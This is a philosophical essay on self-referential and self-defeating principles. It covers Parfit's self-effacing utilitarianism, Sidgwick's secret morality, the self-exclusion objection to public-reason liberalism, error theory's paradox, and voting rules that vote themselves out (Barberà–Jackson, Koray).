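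Tarsney's principle can also become self-referential if Ana's reasons depend on what rationality requires. Suppose a donor lets her choose one of two envelopes for a hospital, and the strength of her reasons depends only on how much money the hospital gets. The right envelope holds 500 pounds. The left one holds 1,000 pounds if rationality forbids her to choose it, and nothing otherwise. Suppose also that she knows her own mental states, is more than half confident in the principle and can work out what it implies.

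- If the principle forbids the left envelope, she is more than half confident that rationality forbids it. She then expects more than 500 pounds from it, so the principle does not forbid it.
- If the principle does not forbid the left envelope, she is less than half confident that rationality forbids it. She then expects less than 500 pounds from it, so the principle does forbid it.

Ana has no consistent view to hold, much like Alpha, who knew whether she believed the sentence "Alpha does not believe that this sentence is true". But suppose Ana had confidence 0.4 in the principle and 0.6 in "take the highest". She would then expect 400 pounds from the left envelope, so the principle would forbid taking it, while the other rule would permit taking it because it might hold 1,000 pounds. Her beliefs would be consistent. The principle gives one verdict for each set of beliefs Ana might have,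 so it does not contradict itself, but in this case she can work out that verdict consistently only if she seriously doubts the principle.

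## Whether a code that rejects itself is thereby refuted

If Ana rejects a principle because she has reasoned badly, her rejection is no evidence against it. Sometimes, though, the grounds for rejecting a principle come from the principle itself. It may imply that nobody ought to believe it, or that nobody may appeal to it in politics, and a group can use a voting rule to vote out that same rule. Critics call such principles self-defeating and often treat this as a refutation. A principle that implies its own falsity is false, but showing that these principles are false requires a further premise, and the strength of the objection depends largely on who has to accept that premise.

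### A morality best kept secret

Utilitarians hold that people ought to do whatever produces the most happiness overall. Suppose that the people of a town almost never lie, and that one of them could spare a friend some misery with a lie that nobody will discover. The lie might weaken the town's honesty if that honesty were fragile, but it is firm, so a utilitarian has reason to allow the lie. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick described the odd result in *Methods of Ethics* that the more firmly people hold to a moral custom, the better the utilitarian case for letting an individual ignore it.

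The permission does good only while few people know about it. Sidgwick concluded in a published book that it may be right to do, and to recommend privately, "what it would not be right to advocate openly". He thought it best to keep this conclusion fairly secret too.

The philosopher Peter Singer applied Sidgwick's distinction to charity in a passage on Pomona College's website. Suppose that people ought to give away half their income. Of 1,000 people with equal incomes, 10 would give half if asked to, and 200 would give a tenth if asked for that instead. Asking for half raises the equivalent of 5 full incomes, and asking for a tenth raises 20. A utilitarian campaigner ought then to ask for a tenth, even though she believes that people ought to give half. Her beliefs do not contradict each other, because one is about what people give and the other is about what she asks for.

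In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) considered the extreme case, in which a theory implies that everyone ought to come to believe some other theory instead. He called such a theory self-effacing, but argued that it could still be true. If we pretend theories have aims, he wrote, a theory's aim is "not to be believed, but to be true". Suppose a demon will torture everyone unless we all give up utilitarianism and become followers of Kant. Utilitarianism then implies that we ought to do so if we can. If we succeed, no utilitarians will be left, but the demon's threat has no bearing on whether utilitarianism was true, just as a demand that we believe the Earth is flat would have no bearing on its shape.

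A self-effacing theory, which requires people not to believe it, contradicts itself if it also requires them to believe every moral truth. If the theory is true, people then have a duty to believe it and a duty not to, which is a contradiction in standard deontic logic. Utilitarianism does not include the second requirement. It assesses beliefs, like everything else, by their effects.

### Indirect and direct self-defeat

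Utilitarianism is a form of consequentialism, which gives everyone the single ultimate aim of making outcomes as good as possible. Parfit called people who are always disposed to pursue this aim "pure do-gooders". In an imaginary community of 100 people, someone with ordinary attachments gets 20 units of happiness a year from family, friends and work, and gives other people 5. A pure do-gooder neglects family and friends, gets only 8 units and gives other people 12. If everyone has ordinary attachments, the yearly total is 100 × 25 = 2,500. If everyone is a pure do-gooder, it is 100 × 20 = 2,000. The outcome is therefore worse when everyone tries to make it best than when everyone has ordinary attachments, which Parfit called indirect collective self-defeat.

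The loss comes from the do-gooders' character, since each of them may always choose the best act available. Parfit notes that such a character could also do harm because people who want someone dead easily believe that the death would be for the best. It is therefore better if they are strongly disposed not to kill, even when they believe that killing would do good. He argues that consequentialism does not fail in its own terms here, because it implies that people ought not to be pure do-gooders.

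The advice can differ for one person. If the other 99 people keep their ordinary attachments, a lot of easily prevented suffering remains, and a single do-gooder might give other people 30 units instead of 12. Her total would be 38 rather than 25, so consequentialism may imply that she ought to give up her attachments. Parfit admitted that she might find this unfair.

A father's love might lead him to save his own child instead of two strangers. Consequentialism can imply both that he ought to have saved the strangers and that he ought to have the love that stopped him. If nobody could have such love and still save the strangers, the two requirements conflict, but they do not contradict each other. Parfit called acts like the father's "blameless wrongdoing".

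One rule of everyday morality is that parents ought to put their own children's welfare first. Ana and Ben have one child each, and each parent can give their own child a benefit of 5 or the other's child a benefit of 10.

| | Ben helps his own child | Ben helps Ana's child |
|---|---|---|
| Ana helps her own child | Each child gets 5 | Ana's child gets 15, Ben's gets 0 |
| Ana helps Ben's child | Ana's child gets 0, Ben's gets 15 | Each child gets 10 |

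Whatever Ben does, Ana's child is 5 units better off if she helps her own child, and the same is true for Ben. If both parents follow the rule perfectly, each child gets 5, but each would get 10 if both parents broke it. Parfit called this direct collective self-defeat, because people defeat their aims by successfully following the rule. In *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?* (1979), he argued that everyday morality can fail in this way because it gives Ana and Ben different aims, while consequentialism cannot because it gives everyone the same aim.

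Parfit thought that direct self-defeat does count against a moral theory. People are supposed to follow a morality together, so it is fair to ask what would happen if they all succeeded. He proposed revising the everyday rule so that, in cases like this, both parents ought to help the other's child. The original rule is not contradictory, since both parents can obey it, but his argument does not require a contradiction. A defender could reply that the rule concerns what parents do for their children, not how well the children fare, though this is more convincing for reading bedtime stories than for paying for an operation.

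*On Indirectly Self-defeating Moral Theories* (2008) argues against Parfit's view that there need be nothing wrong with a theory that is only indirectly self-defeating. Parfit himself raised the objection that his view is hardest to accept when people cannot change. Suppose that belief in consequentialism had turned everyone into pure do-gooders for life. Nobody could then change, even if the theory implied that they should. That would be a reason to regret that anyone had come to believe the theory, but not evidence that it is false.

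### The demand for publicity

Many philosophers think that a moral principle, unlike a theory about the shape of the Earth, must be one that people can openly endorse. The political philosopher John Rawls required that people be able to accept principles of justice while knowing that everyone else accepts them too. Bernard Williams condemned Sidgwick's position as "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. The phrase suggests a few officials who know the real principles and manage a population that doesn't know them.

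Utilitarianism can imply its own falsity when combined with a publicity condition, the requirement that a moral principle is correct only if people may openly avow it.

1. Suppose that utilitarianism is correct.
2. Open avowal of it would reduce happiness. So people may not openly avow it.
3. By the publicity condition, it is not correct.

The argument is valid, and it refutes utilitarianism if openly avowing the theory would reduce happiness and the publicity condition is true. It does not create a liar paradox, because the falsity of utilitarianism does not imply its truth.

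A utilitarian can reject the publicity condition, and whether she should depends partly on what morality is. J. L. Mackie, who believed that people invent morality, called one form of utilitarianism "the ethics of fantasy" because hardly anyone would live up to it. Parfit granted that this complaint is plausible if morality is an invention. On several other views, he thought, we can hope but not assume that the best theory is not too demanding. The case for publicity seems to depend on what morality is in the same way. If people make moral principles to justify their conduct to one another, a principle that nobody may mention is useless for that purpose. But if people discover moral truths, some of them might be harmful to announce, as an accurate recipe for a poison can be.

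In *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick, arguing that the possibility of a secret morality helps to explain why we should accept consequentialism even while we disapprove of some of its implications. This explanation seems too convenient, because a consequentialist could use it to dismiss any disapproval. Utilitarians also have their own reason to distrust secrecy, since nobody can correct the mistakes of officials whose principles are secret. A utilitarian who counts all the effects may therefore seldom find a secret policy worthwhile.

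### Laws that all reasonable people can accept

Rawls and other "political liberals" defend a principle about law that makes a similar demand. Roughly, nobody may use a doctrine to justify laws unless all reasonable citizens can accept it. These liberals argue that coercing people on the basis of a religion or philosophy they reasonably reject is disrespectful. But the principle is also a doctrine that liberals use to justify laws, and believers who think a state should uphold the true faith are unlikely to accept it.

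Estlund (1998), in *The Insularity of the Reasonable*, argued that the principle applies to itself, since the moral reasons for applying it to other doctrines are also reasons for applying it to itself. He called a principle self-excluding if it fails its own test of admissibility, and reserved "self-defeating" for a view that implies its own falsity. He borrowed an example from the philosopher David Lyons. Some lawyers hold that judges should interpret the US Constitution only by doctrines found in its original text. That doctrine may not be in the text, and would then fail its own test, but it would have passed if the framers had included it.

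A self-excluding principle can be true. Suppose the liberal principle is true and some reasonable citizens reject it. Officials then must not appeal to religion to justify a law, and they must not appeal to the principle to explain why. Their position is awkward but consistent. They resemble the believer in "You ought not to believe this claim", which was true under a norm against false belief although nobody ought to believe it.

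Bespalov (2021), in *Against Public Reason's Alleged Self-Defeat*, set out the objection that Joseph Raz, Steven Wall and others have made:

1. Coercive laws are legitimate only if they rest on reasons that all may reasonably be expected to accept.
2. Not everyone may reasonably be expected to accept the reasons for claim 1.
3. Claim 1 must meet its own standard.
4. So claim 1 is illegitimate.

A principle can be illegitimate without being false. Wall complains that liberals who enforce a standard they cannot justify to everyone are authoritarian about morality, which is what they accuse others of. That would make them hypocrites, but it would not make their principle contradictory. The objection becomes a refutation if we add that the principle is true only if it is justifiable to everyone it binds, because its truth would then imply that it is false.

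### Who counts as reasonable?

Liberals can answer that the principle requires acceptance only by reasonable citizens, and that anyone who rejects it is not reasonable. Estlund showed that a principle of this form passes its own test only if it refers to what he called an insular group, whose members all think that every member's acceptance is necessary and that nobody else's is. A rival principle that admitted only doctrines all redheads can accept would exclude itself, because many redheads would reject it.

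Lister (2010), in *Liberal Foundations of Democratic Authority*, argued that insular groups, whose members consider all and only one another reasonable, are hard to find. Suppose citizens' outlooks lie on a line from 0 to 10, and people consider anyone within 2 points of themselves reasonable. If the principle treats the outlooks from 4 to 6 as reasonable, someone at 4 will object that it leaves out 3, and someone at 6 that it leaves out 7. For the group to be insular, the person at 4 would have to consider a distant outlook at 6 reasonable and a neighbouring one at 3 unreasonable. Narrowing the group does not help, because even a group made up only of people at 5 would consider others reasonable.

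Estlund later proposed that being reasonable includes accepting the correct standard of reasonableness. Lister pointed out that this makes it true by definition that reasonable people accept the standard. The principle then doesn't exclude itself, but passing its own test no longer supports it.

More than one principle can also pass its own test. Estlund imagined that the Branch Davidians, a religious sect based in Waco, Texas, might all agree that only their own members' objections matter. The principle "Use only doctrines that all Branch Davidians can accept" would then meet its own standard as well as the liberal principle meets its own. Self-approval is therefore no reason to choose one principle over the other, just as it was no reason to trust one consumer magazine over another. Estlund concluded that liberals must claim that their principle is true as well as acceptable, and he amended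 it to require truth of this one doctrine and no other.

Others have tried to keep the principle from applying to itself. *Self-defeat and the foundations of public reason*, by Sameer Bajaj, treats it as a moral standard for the rules that states impose, not as one of those rules. Bespalov objected that this deprives it of most of its political use, because liberals could then never write it into a constitution. That seems to go too far, since liberals could write it in, but it would then be a law and would have to meet its own standard.

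Kevin Vallier argued that disagreement about the public justification principle matters only if some critically important law depends on it, which is rare, because people have many other reasons to support such laws. Bespalov replied that this concedes that the principle fails in theory and makes it unimportant in practice. Another version of the principle lets each citizen accept a law for her own reasons. In *Convergence liberalism and the problem of disagreement concerning public justification*, Billingham describes Wall's dilemma for supporters of this version. If they exempt it from its own test, they impose it in the way they condemn. If they apply the test, few laws, if any, will pass.

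Bespalov's own defence relies on peace instead of equal respect. Citizens who think it wrong to impose their morality through the state have reason to accept the principle, while those who think it right treat politics as war, which liberals then cannot avoid fighting. This division seems too crude. A voter who supports a ban on factory farming because she thinks the practice cruel is using the law to impose a moral view, but she is not at war with anyone if she accepts defeat at the next election.

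### "All moral claims are false"

Mackie also held that ordinary moral claims are all false, because they presuppose objective values and no such values exist. Philosophers call this view error theory. Harrop (2016), in *A Semantic Paradox concerning Error Theory*, argued that it leads to a contradiction:

1. "Murder is wrong" is a moral claim, so it is false.
2. Therefore "Murder is not wrong" is true.
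3. But "Murder is not wrong" is a moral claim too, so it is false.

Harrop listed four ways an error theorist can respond to the argument: deny that either a claim or its denial must be true, accept that some moral claims are true, hold that moral claims are neither true nor false, or reject step 3. Only the last seemed to him a real option for someone who wants to remain an error theorist.

Step 3 sounds right because people who say that something is not wrong usually mean that it is permissible. The philosopher Charles Pigden, whom Harrop quotes, denied that "not wrong" implies "permissible". In a world without moral properties, murder is neither wrong nor permissible, just as a stone is unmarried but not a bachelor.

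This reply requires the error theorist to reject standard deontic logic, in which whatever is not forbidden is permitted. She must reject it anyway, because it makes every theorem obligatory and error theory implies that nothing is obligatory.

Harrop thought the reply commits the error theorist to the view that the denial of a moral claim is never a moral claim. His counterexample was "It is not the case that murder is not permissible", a denial that amounts to "Murder is permissible". But she can say, more carefully, that every claim that ascribes a moral property to something is false. "Murder is permissible" ascribes one, so it is false, and so is Harrop's double denial. "Murder is not permissible" ascribes none and is true. On this view, no claim is both true and false. She needs the more careful wording even without Harrop's objection, because "Murder is wrong or grass is green" contains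 a moral word and is true.

Error theory, formulated as "All moral claims are false", does not apply to itself, because it ascribes falsity to claims and falsity is not a moral property. Suppose we counted it as a moral claim anyway. If it were true, it would be false, so it is false. Some other moral claim must therefore be true. We would have proved that there is a moral truth without knowing anything about morality. In the same way, anyone who counted "All astrological claims are false" as an astrological claim could prove that some astrological claim is true. The mistake in both cases is to count the theory as one of the claims it is about.

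### Voting rules that lose their own vote

A rule for making decisions can fail its own test in a more literal way. Suppose a club of 100 members passes motions, including motions to change its voting threshold, when the votes in favour reach that threshold. Sixty members would most like a threshold of 66 votes, and forty would most like 51. If the threshold is 51, the sixty have enough votes to raise it to 66, and the forty then have too few to lower it.

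Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, call a voting rule self-stable if no rival rule has enough supporters to replace it under the rule itself. In the club, a threshold of 66 is self-stable and a threshold of 51 is not. The thresholds from 61 to 65 are nobody's favourite, but they are self-stable too, because only sixty members want a higher threshold, which is too few to adopt one.

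In the model, voters do not yet know which proposals they will face. Each has some probability of favouring a change, and each wants to be on the winning side. Suppose six of ten voters each have a 99 per cent chance of favouring any given change, and the other four each have a 1 per cent chance. If exactly three voters favour a change, they almost certainly come from the six, so each of the six has slightly less than an even chance of being among them. If exactly four do, the chance is nearly two in three. Each of the six therefore wants a threshold of four votes. By similar reasoning, each of the other four wants a threshold of eight. Only thresholds of seven and eight are self-stable.

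Majority rule, with a threshold of six, is not self-stable in this group, because the six can lower it to four. Yet Barberà and Jackson show that majority rule maximizes the voters' total expected satisfaction in their model, whatever the probabilities are. A rule can therefore be voted out under its own procedure and still be the best rule by a reasonable standard. Barberà and Jackson aimed to explain which constitutions last and did not claim that those constitutions are better.

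Some groups have no self-stable rule. One example is a group of five voters whose favourite thresholds are 2, 2, 2, 3 and 4.

| Votes needed | Voters who can change the rule | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All five | 2 |
| 2 | Voters 4 and 5 | 3 |
| 3 | Voters 1, 2 and 3 | 2 |
| 4 | Voters 1 to 4 | 3 |
| 5 | All five | 4 |

The group could alternate between thresholds of 2 and 3 for as long as anyone kept proposing changes. This is not a contradiction, because the thresholds are in force at different times, like the old and new versions of an amending clause. A contradiction would arise under a code where one rule is right for every group at all times and the right rule is always self-stable.

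Societies can avoid the problem by using a separate rule for amendments. Barberà and Jackson prove that majority rule for ordinary business, combined with unanimity for changes to the voting rule, is self-stable in every society. This is because at least one voter always opposes raising the threshold above a majority, and at least one opposes lowering it. An amending rule that is easier to satisfy than the ordinary rule makes the ordinary rule less stable. In California, school bonds once needed two-thirds of the vote, but voters could change that requirement by a simple majority. In 2000 they lowered it to 55 per cent, in a ballot measure that passed with 53.4 per cent.

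Their result concerns voting rules that treat all voters equally. According to *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), Azrieli and Kim later extended the analysis to rules that give some voters more weight than others.

### Rules that always choose themselves

Koray (2000), in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems*, set a harder test than self-stability. A self-stable rule only has to survive challenges, whereas Koray asked whether a rule would choose itself from a list of rival rules. His voters judge rules only by their results, so if one rule would choose a park and another a library, everyone who prefers the park ranks the first rule above the second.

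Koray and Slinko (2006), in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*, show how a familiar method fails this test. Three voters rank five options, from best to worst:

- Voter 1: a, b, c, d, e
- Voter 2: a, b, c, d, e
- Voter 3: e, b, c, d, a

The Borda count gives an option 4 points for each first place, 3 for each second place, and so on down to 0. Option b wins with 9 points, and option a comes second with 8. If the voters then use the Borda count to choose between the Borda count and a dictatorship of voter 1, the dictatorship wins by two votes to one, because it would produce a, which voters 1 and 2 prefer to b.

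Koray proved that this problem is very general. His theorem concerns rules that meet two conditions:

- Neutrality: the rule treats all options alike, whatever their names.
- Unanimity: if everyone ranks the same option first, the rule chooses it.

Such a rule is universally self-selective if it picks itself whatever the voters prefer and whatever finite list of rival rules it faces. If a rival would produce the same result, the tie may be broken in the rule's favour. Koray proved that a neutral and unanimous rule is universally self-selective if and only if it is dictatorial, meaning that one voter's favourite always wins. Like Arrow's theorem, this theorem applies when there are three or more options.

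A dictatorship passes because the dictator ranks rules by their results, and no rule gives her a better result than her own favourite. The proof that only a dictatorship passes depends on the freedom to choose any rivals. Suppose that a rule picks b from five options. For any shorter list that includes b, we can find rival rules that would produce exactly the other options on that list. The rule picks itself from among these rivals only if it would also pick b from the shorter list. It must therefore keep its choice whenever losing options are removed, which the Borda count fails to do when only a and b remain. Koray showed that this consistency amounts to Arrow's condition that the group's ranking of two options must not depend on how voters rank a third, and Arrow's theorem then rules out everything except dictatorship.

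Koray and Slinko thought the test too severe, because a rule has to defeat even absurd rivals that no society would consider. They proved that some non-dictatorial rules select themselves if a constitution bars inefficient rivals, meaning rules that sometimes choose an option when everyone prefers another. The Borda count still fails, because a dictator never does this and dictatorship therefore remains a permitted rival. Koray and Slinko also describe an approach by Houy in which voters judge rules on their own merits, so that someone could oppose a dictatorship even if she likes its results.

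A code is therefore impossible to satisfy if it requires a group to use a universally self-selective rule, accepts Koray's two conditions and forbids dictatorship. If it also implies that groups can always do what they ought to do, it contradicts itself. The natural requirement to drop is self-selection. The Borda count lost to a dictatorship because two voters happened to prefer what the dictator would have chosen, which is no reason to think dictatorship is the better rule.
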